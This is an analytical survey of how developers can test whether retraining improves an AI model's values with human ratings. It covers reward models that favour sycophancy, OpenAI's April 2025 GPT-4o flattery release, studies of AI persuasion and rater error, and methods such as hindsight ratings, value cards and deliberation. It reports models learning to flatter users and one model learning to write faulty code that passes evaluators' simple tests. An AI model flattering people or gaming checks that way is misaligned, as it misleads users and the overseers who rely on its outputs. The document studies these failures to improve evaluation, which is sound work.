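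Average rewards can also mislead. Suppose corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5, and the tenth, an especially persuasive one, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average −0.25, which is worse than corrections. With light training (β = 0.5), the share of answers that agree falls from 20% to 19.6%. With stronger training (β = 3), it rises to 91%. This happens because training weights each answer by the exponential of β times its score, so a high β heavily favors the few persuasive answers. A developer who checks a model early in training could therefore conclude that flattery is declining just before it rises sharply.

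Let *P* be the probability that raters choose a given agreeing answer over a given correction. Shapira and colleagues also show that light training increases agreement when the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over such pairs is above zero, provided the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices. Agreement can fall even when agreeing answers win more than half the time, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. For example, if *P* is 60% in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of the time, but the average is about −0.1, so agreement falls.

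Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a mistaken hint from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Accepting the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correcting it scored higher for the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, a simple substitute for training, made agreement with the mistake more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second. The theory's mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which no developer has.

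### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

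Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The company's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update, choosing the positive reactions of users over the vague objections of a few experts.

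By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI describes the release as "the wrong call".

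The user test wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI's small-scale tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had just been trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely even if the model was getting worse. OpenAI doesn't say how strongly users preferred the update. It attributes the failure to several changes together, including how the model remembered users, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

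Unlike ordinary users, the expert testers spent a long time with each new model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. But they couldn't say exactly what was wrong, which made their concerns easy to overrule. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user metrics look good. Before a test, other developers could decide how much weight to give expert objections, because it's tempting to discount them once the win rate is known.

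### How people rate flattering chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments to measure how flattery affects both ratings and the people who give them. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported the narrator or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't.

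In both experiments, people rated the quality of the supportive answers about 9% higher. Yet these answers also made people more convinced that they were right, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% among the readers and 10% among those discussing their own conflict. This is close to the case of the missed wedding. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and nobody checked who was at fault in the conflicts from participants' own lives, so some of those people may have owed no apology.

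*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. One prioritized accuracy over agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version that prioritized accuracy ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

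In a separate experiment, 200 people each used one of the four chatbot versions to discuss questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

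Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer. It also didn't separate disagreement from tone. The accurate version may have seemed cold, and people might be happy with a chatbot that corrected them kindly.

But more flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which was already quite agreeable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied the amount of flattery in five steps. In most conditions, people found answers warmest when they were affirming but balanced, and less warm when they were openly sycophantic. Raters will probably notice when a model gushes, but they are less likely to notice when it has learned how much agreement people enjoy.

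For the same reason, a fall in ratings doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values have got worse. If a developer trains an agreeable model to stand by correct answers, raters may like it less and rate it lower, even though its values have improved.

### Persuasion, length and style

Persuasion can work on anyone, while flattery works mainly on people whose own beliefs or actions are being discussed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance. The AI models still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as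 effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Much of this lead came from how much the AI models wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100.

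People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is the most worrying result for a preference test. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. So if training teaches a model to make more claims in each answer, raters may find it more informative even if the extra claims are false. However, these people were judging a conversation partner who was trying to persuade them, and someone comparing two answers side by side may be more critical.

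Format affects ratings too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human choices from the training data of several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. A model that learned only to write in bullet points might therefore win well over half its comparisons. Some of the preference for lists may be justified, because answers with lists may also be better organised or more complete.

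To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add padding, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with these features. Raters don't seem to like length for its own sake, which fits the persuasion results, where longer replies worked because they contained more claims.

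### When the feedback model shares the raters' mistakes

After self-feedback training, a developer wants to know whether human raters agree with the feedback model that the answers improved. Their agreement is good evidence of improvement only if the raters and the feedback model tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose a new answer is as likely to be worse as better, and the feedback model and the raters are each right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer that both prefer has a 90% chance of being better. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance remains 75%, however many raters there are. The real chance could be lower, because training favours answers that the feedback model overrates.

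Preference models learn from people's ratings, so they are likely to share people's mistakes. Even in constitutional AI, the helpfulness ratings came from crowdworkers. If those crowdworkers slightly favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, the preference model could learn the same habit, and new crowdworkers would then approve of the result.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with people's on 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. Each question had a neutral answer and a more flattering version of it. Reward models and people both chose the flattering version roughly half the time, but often for different questions. The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on about 40% of the pairs. Unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 50%, so the tendency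 to choose the same answers was weak.

General-purpose language models acting as judges favored flattery much more strongly, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time. Self-feedback training often relies on this kind of judge. Shapira and colleagues see their own results as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or supervision by models, but these figures suggest that the replacement could make sycophancy worse. A human test is more useful, though, when the judge is much more biased than people are, because people would then often reject answers that the judge overrated.

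A developer can estimate how many mistakes the feedback model and the raters share by giving both the same questions with known answers. If each is wrong on 25% of the questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 6%. If both are wrong on the same 20%, human approval adds little to the feedback model's rating on similar questions.

### Do the defences work?

The most direct way to measure whether raters fall for persuasive mistakes is to use questions with known answers. The wrong answers shown to raters should come from the newly trained model, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted far more of the trained model's mistakes than of the original model's. A check that used only the original model's mistakes would have made the evaluators look more reliable than they were.

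Questions of value have no such answer key, but a developer can describe the same conflict to the model twice, once from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts. The version without instructions told both sides that they weren't in the wrong in 24.6% of cases, compared with 19.4% for the accurate version and 62.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. This test can show that a model is telling people what they want to hear without anyone having to decide who was right. If the rate of telling both sides they weren't in the wrong rises after training along with the win rate, flattery is a likely reason for the higher win rate. A model could also lower the first rate by blaming both sides, so the developer should count those cases too.

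Matching answers for length and format reduces the advantage of style, but it can also remove a real improvement, such as an extra paragraph warning about a drug interaction. It also doesn't make raters better at spotting falsehoods, since the AI models Hackenburg and colleagues restricted were still as persuasive as trained debaters. It's better to run the comparison with and without matching. If the new model wins 58% of ordinary comparisons but only 51% of matched ones, most of its lead depends on length or format, and someone should check whether the extra material is true and useful.

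Sharma and colleagues recommend giving raters assistance but did not test it. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study already had some fact-checking aids, yet their error rates rose after the models were trained. Those who answered questions could read the whole passage, and those who judged programs could write their own tests and run the code. The programming model had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write faulty programs that also passed the simple tests people tend to write. Aids are more likely to help if raters have time to use them and if the aids check something that training didn't reward. An AI fact-checker related to the feedback model could bring back the shared mistakes, especially as annotators tend to adopt an AI's suggestions.

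Sharma and colleagues also mention debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides. A critic might be particularly useful for personal advice, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. But if raters are swayed by the number of claims rather than their truth, a critic could also talk them out of a good answer. The developer should therefore give both answers a critic, limit the critiques to the same length, and try the critics first on questions with known answers. If the critics reduce raters' acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 45%, but also reduce their acceptance of correct answers from 85% to 65%, the raters have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

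An easier approach is to warn raters about flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. The change in perception might correct some ratings, but raters still influenced by the flattery may also misjudge whether the advice was good. Asking raters for their reasons is unlikely to expose the problem, since people will readily defend a choice they never made.

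It may help more to have someone other than the user rate the answers. In the live comparisons described earlier, the same person writes the messages and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this produces more sycophantic models, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that share it. Existing evidence suggests independent raters help somewhat. The crowdworkers who judged flattering rewrites for Bharadwaj and colleagues showed no overall preference for flattery. But the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study were independent too, and some still favoured persuasive falsehoods. Cheng and colleagues' readers favoured supportive answers about as much as people discussing their own conflicts did, though the readers were asked to put themselves in the narrator's place.

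Independent raters, who didn't write the messages, know less than the user about what the user needed. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam may be right to prefer the encouraging answer. The developer can collect both judgments by having an independent rater judge each live conversation too. If users prefer the new model 57% of the time and independent raters prefer it 49% of the time, the new model may only have become better at pleasing the person talking to it.

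## From quick ratings to considered judgment

A rater usually reads two answers once and picks one within a minute or two. Even a careful rater who sees through flattery might choose differently after learning more about the subject, sleeping on it or talking it over. That later choice is closer to a considered judgment, one that a person would stand by when informed and given time to reflect, so it should matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a model's values have improved.

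### What makes a judgment considered

The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to start from judgments made under good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists three conditions. The person must be able to reach the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. They must be in a fit state to decide, not frightened or upset. And they must want to get it right, with nothing to gain or lose from the result. A crowdworker paid by the task meets the last condition only partly, because they don't care which model wins but do gain from finishing quickly.

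Rawls also set aside judgments that people make with little confidence, and Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* excludes those that aren't stable over time as well. Developers do something similar when they drop comparisons on which the rater was unsure. Some philosophers object that discarding unsure judgments can remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. For example, someone with far-right views might feel only a faint pull towards equality and discard it for that reason. Dropping unsure ratings could likewise leave a test with the views of its most dogmatic raters.

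Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, starts from considered judgments. A person looks for general principles that would explain their judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing. Suppose a rater prefers a chatbot that helps a worried father secretly read his teenage daughter's messages, but also believes that nobody should read private messages without permission. They can give up the preference or make an exception for parents. If they make the exception, they should test it on other cases, such as a husband who wants to read his wife's messages "for her safety". In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Nobody could consider all of these, so real procedures can only approach the ideal.

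Good conditions for judgment do not guarantee a good verdict either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be able, calm, sincere and confident, and still be grossly mistaken.

The political scientist James Fishkin applied a similar idea to public opinion. An ordinary poll records what people think about questions they have barely considered. Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it were well informed and had talked the matter through. Organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again.

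*Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* defends using public opinion in Rawls's method as a source of considered judgments about particular cases, because philosophers' verdicts are more likely to reflect principles they already hold. This is a reason to prefer public raters to ethicists, but it doesn't show that every opinion in a quick poll is a considered judgment.

### Four gaps between a rating and a considered judgment

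Suppose the old model advises the worried father to talk to his daughter first, the retrained model explains how to install a monitoring app, and a rater picks the retrained model's answer. This choice could differ from the rater's considered judgment for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The rater may lack information, such as whether the app is legal or what tends to happen when a teenager finds it on her phone. Spending another hour comparing the two answers wouldn't give them that information.

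Raters may also lack time. Perhaps they know enough but didn't think of the daughter's point of view in half a minute. More time helps only if people use it well, and pausing to reflect did not make the philosophers any less swayed by the order of the dilemmas.

The rater may have no clear reason for the choice. They might like practical help or believe in parental authority. These reasons lead to different verdicts on the husband who wants to track his wife, so a developer who sees only the choice can't tell which change in values the rater approved of.

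Finally, the rater may prefer something they don't endorse. As a parent, they would want the instructions, but they may think a chatbot shouldn't give them out. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't. Information and time may not narrow this gap, because the rater already knows what they want.

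Someone with a non-attitude has no judgment to uncover in the first place, though reflection might help them form one.

### Better preferences or a different standard?

One response to these gaps is to keep human preferences as the target and measure them better. The main argument for this is that there is no alternative. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgment. If that is right, the faults of quick ratings are a reason to collect better human judgments rather than to adopt a standard that bypasses people.

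In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target even when people are well informed. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only evidence about those. They accept that aiming for what people would want if they knew more or thought harder is a partial solution. But preferences can also change without anyone learning anything, as when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings or take up a new way of life. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot every day for a year may sincerely prefer flattery while knowing all the facts about it. Asking what they prefer, however carefully, won't settle whether the chatbot should flatter them.

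Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. They suggest that a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It should also let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people, which may mean refusing to help harm them. They add that developers already do something like this when they ask raters which answer is more harmless, because the raters then judge the answers against a standard, regardless of what they would personally like to receive.

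In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether the model should write the stories. The majority also shouldn't always decide, because if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, they will approve a harmful answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better to choose raters from among the people most exposed to the harm.

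Defenders of preferences can reply that norms need a source, and that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves want people to agree on them. Where people haven't agreed, the proposal lets developers use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But a developer may guess in its own favour, and the obvious way to check the guess is to ask people. Role norms also leave hard cases open. A good assistant helps the father and respects the daughter, but the norm doesn't settle what the assistant should do when it can't do both.

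Better elicitation can't replace norms, because it already depends on them. Anyone who tries to elicit better preferences has to decide which facts a rater needs, what counts as a balanced briefing, and when a change of mind is learning and when it is manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can use different systems.

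Both sides of the dispute need human judgments for a before-and-after test, and they differ mostly about what to ask. A developer can ask raters both "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer is closer to how a good assistant should respond?" If the retrained model wins 58% of comparisons on the first question and 46% on the second, raters enjoy the new behaviour but don't endorse it. The second question helps only to separate what raters enjoy from what they endorse, since people can answer it as hastily as the first.

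### Rating after the consequences

The most direct way to supply missing information is to show raters what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and that the advice itself can make this prediction too optimistic. For example, a salesman who falsely claims that every television has the feature customers want will get good ratings until they use the televisions they bought.

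Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings an AI judge gave straight after the conversation, the other from ratings the judge gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. The researchers then had 200 people from Prolific try the chatbots, half using each version. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

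| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The published spread of the ratings implies that the difference between the chatbots has a standard error of about 0.14 points in the immediate ratings and 0.19 in the later ones. The immediate difference was therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but the later one was more than five standard errors. An ordinary preference test would have shown a tie, even though users of one chatbot regretted their purchases almost three times as often.

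Shopping suits this method unusually well because a buyer can find out within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution. The father's decision, by contrast, may affect his family for years, and nobody will know how the alternative would have gone. The test also gave no new information to people who bought nothing, so it would tend to miss cases where a chatbot wrongly talks people out of a good purchase.

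When Liang and colleagues use hindsight in training, a model simulates the outcomes. They argue that errors in the simulation don't encourage the chatbot to mislead people, because the model can simulate outcomes without access to the chatbot's answer. This removes one incentive to mislead, but the simulation could still favour one kind of advice. If simulated daughters always forgive their fathers, raters will approve of the monitoring app. And if the feedback model writes the outcomes, its own assumptions about the world will influence a test that was supposed to be independent of it.

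People also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was luck. Advising someone to apologise to their brother may be sound even if the brother hangs up. Showing raters several plausible outcomes instead of one should reduce this problem.

### Asking for values instead of choices

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them in a situation and then judge answers by that. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and sees as part of living well. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open for practical reasons, but looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.

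The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. When someone answered with a slogan like "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about choices in the person's own life and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then summarised the person's value on a card, which they could edit. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

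GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. They judged, for example, that helping a user put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gains from the votes for B. One value, "informed autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. The method can therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, although a single example is weak evidence.

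About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% said they had gained respect for the others. But neither figure shows that anyone's judgment became more considered, and the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

The stories are the weakest part. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Because a good storyteller can make many changes look wise, a simple control would be to show half the participants the reverse story. If 70% say that a character who moves from A to B became wiser, and 65% say the same of a character who moves from B to A, their ratings mostly reflect how the stories are told.

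Klingefjord and colleagues designed the cards as a target for training, but a developer could also use them in a before-and-after test. One group of people would write the cards before training, and another would judge which model's answers follow them better. This would show what raters approved of as well as which model they chose. But if the developer also trained the model on the cards, the test would measure only how well the model had learned them.

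### CoVal: criteria from a crowd

OpenAI's researchers have tried collecting choices and reasons together. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 invented prompts on which people's values differ. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 to 10, where a negative score meant that the answer should avoid what the criterion described. They could also add their own criteria.

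In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The crowd's criteria included warning him about the legal risks, stating a clear moral objection, and keeping a neutral tone instead of scolding him, though the last two are hard to combine.

After removing unclear or irrelevant material, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they published in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. The core version, which a language model helped to write under human review, keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. For the hiring question, the core version omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone, which makes the participants look more unanimous than they were.

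The criteria can then produce a score for any answer. In the full version, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only a little extra weight. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one participant writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10, because other participants never saw it. One person's strong opinion can therefore count as much as the moderate agreement of sixteen. The core version avoids this by simply counting the share of its criteria that an answer meets.

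To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues ran a follow-up on 140 of the prompts with 982 people (685 returning participants and 297 new ones). For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's earlier favourite answer and two rewrites by a language model. One rewrite worked in up to three of the crowd's criteria, while the other was meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Both new and returning participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the full scores matched that order on 75% of pairs and the core scores on 76%.

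Averaging explains much of the gap between 60% and 75%. Suppose an individual agrees with the crowd's order on 70% of pairs. A score that matches the crowd 75% of the time will match the individual about 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time. Even a score that always matched the crowd would match the individual only 70% of the time.

The 75% also depends on which answers people compared. On the four original answers, the full scores matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and the core scores on 58%, although the same participants supplied both the criteria and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. Still, it would be unwise to expect 75% agreement on a newly trained model's answers.

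The results show that people's stated criteria carry over, to some extent, to new answers and new people. This is useful in a before-and-after test, because a win rate doesn't show what raters liked. When Hitzig and colleagues scored how two versions of GPT-5 answered a parent who wanted to talk to their child about "our beliefs on being gay", both kept a neutral tone. Only the version that reasons before answering encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and supplied at least three conversation starters and a short script. A developer can see how the versions differ, and anyone who thinks a criterion is misguided can remove it and check whether the ranking changes.

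None of this is evidence of reflection, because participants rated the criteria straight after ranking the answers, without new information, extra time or discussion. Seeing the six criteria may also have made them think of reasons that had not influenced their choices.

The follow-up couldn't settle this either, because it compared the criteria with another set of quick rankings. If reflection changes people's minds, considered criteria should sometimes disagree with quick rankings, so a close match doesn't show that the criteria reflect considered judgment. A better test would be to ask the same people to rank the answers again after a week with relevant facts and opposing arguments. If the criteria predicted these later rankings better than people's own first rankings did, they would have captured something the quick rankings missed.

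### Rating after discussion

Fishkin's method addresses the lack of information, time and reasons all at once, and it can change people's views. In 2019, he and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the most divisive policies, compared with a control group that did not attend.

But discussion can also polarize people. In Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The groups' views mostly became more extreme and more uniform, even in the answers members gave privately afterwards. The results may differ from Fishkin's because his participants met people from the other party and had moderators and balanced materials, while the Colorado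 groups mostly heard arguments from their own side. Neither study involved rating chatbot answers, so it's hard to say how much discussion would change a before-and-after test.

Conformity alone could change the result a lot. Suppose 60% of raters initially prefer the retrained model, and they discuss the answers in random groups of nine. If every group adopts the view of its initial majority, about 73% of the groups will prefer the retrained model. The win rate rises by 13 points although nobody has learned anything. The estimate also becomes less certain, because 270 raters in 30 such groups give only 30 independent opinions.

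The developer can look for conformity by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion. If groups that started with opposite majorities move in the same direction, a good argument or a new fact is a likely cause. If each group moves towards its own majority, conformity is more likely. A control group should rate the same answers twice without discussion, since people may change their minds on a second reading anyway. Some groups should also skip the first rating, because people who have already given a rating may be reluctant to change it.

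The organisers can also distort the result through the briefing they give raters. A briefing on monitoring apps that opens with a kidnapping will probably lead to different ratings from one that opens with a teenager discovering that her father has been spying on her. Fishkin addresses this by having people with opposing views check the materials. A developer can go further by having supporters of each answer write a briefing, then giving both briefings to every group but varying the order. If changing the order changes which model wins, the result is an effect of how raters were briefed.

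The developer should be even more suspicious of AI assistance, because it makes interviews and summaries so much easier. GPT-4 wrote the stories for Klingefjord and colleagues, and language models helped clean and condense the criteria in CoVal. As with AI fact-checkers, the developer should use a model unrelated to the feedback model and give some raters no AI help.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single considered judgment to find. What people conclude can depend on what they read and how someone frames the arguments, so two equally fair procedures might lead the same person to opposite verdicts. This limits the claim that people only need better elicitation. But it doesn't favour quick ratings, which also depend on wording and on what the rater notices. A verdict deserves more trust if several reasonable procedures produce it than if only one does. If raters prefer the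 retrained model after seeing likely consequences, after a week's thought and in groups with different briefings, the preference is at least robust. If they prefer it only after one particular briefing, the developer should report that.

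## How many ratings are needed, what they cost, and when an AI judge can help

A developer who collects too few ratings can miss a real change, but collecting more than needed wastes money that could have paid for better-informed raters.

### How many comparisons a test needs

The number depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Developers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equally good models (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). If raters would prefer the retrained model at a rate *p* in the long run, then distinguishing *p* from 50% takes

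*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

comparisons. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single comparison between equal models, and the square root is the standard deviation when the win rate is *p*.

For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.418)², or about 1.95, and dividing it by 0.05² gives about 780 comparisons. The formula gives 2,180 for 53% and 4,900 for 52%. The numerator barely changes, so halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

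The Collective Constitutional AI study used 500 comparisons for each pair of models. With only that many, a simple test would detect a true win rate of 53% about 27% of the time. A result needs to reach about 54.4% to count as significant, so whenever the test did detect the lead, the measured win rate would overstate it.

The *p* in the formula is the observed win rate, which disagreement among raters reduces. A model that is better on 60% of items may win only 55% of comparisons, which raises the number of ratings needed from about 190 to 780.

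Ties further increase the number of ratings needed. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 trained annotators compare chatbot answers in seven languages. They declared a tie in 14% of judgments on overall quality, but in 95% of those on safety. If only 5.4% of comparisons produce a winner, a developer needs about 14,400 comparisons to get 780 decisive ones. The instructions in that study were mostly everyday requests that seldom raised a question of safety, so a test of values can avoid many of these extra comparisons by using prompts on which a model's values matter.

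### Repeated raters and prompts

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but ratings by the same person, or of answers to the same prompt, tend to agree. With an added term, the earlier correction for raters who work in groups covers both cases.

If each rater makes *m* comparisons with correlation *r* between them, and each prompt gets *k* ratings with correlation *s*, the developer should multiply the number of comparisons by roughly

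1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* + (*k* − 1) × *s*

Suppose each rater makes 20 comparisons, whose results have a correlation of 0.05, and each prompt gets 10 ratings, which have a correlation of 0.1. The multiplier is 1 + 0.95 + 0.9 = 2.85, so the study needs about 6,200 comparisons instead of 2,180. These correlations are illustrative, and a pilot with a few dozen raters can give a rough estimate of the real ones.

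*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found, using existing collections of ratings, that the best number of raters per item depends heavily on how the analysis treats raters. In the DICES collection, the number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for the same raters rating multiple items. In a collection of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis assumed that separate groups of raters had worked on separate batches, because each group's habits would affect its results. It's therefore better to give every rater a random mix of prompts than to hand each batch to a different team.

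### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

For estimating a simple win rate, adding prompts usually improves precision more than adding raters per prompt. Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 ratings, and ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. If each rating is of a different prompt, all 2,000 are independent, ignoring any correlation between ratings by the same person. Five ratings on each of 400 prompts give only as much precision as 2,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 1,100, independent ratings.

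*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. The findings probably differ because the studies measured different things. The second was designed to account for how much responses to the same item vary, which a single rating can't reveal. A developer needs many raters per dilemma to learn how the public divides over each one, but many dilemmas to measure an overall win rate.

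Prompts can also be expensive. If writing a prompt costs *w* and rating it once costs *c*, the most efficient number of raters per prompt is about

√((*w* / *c*) × (1 − *s*) / *s*)

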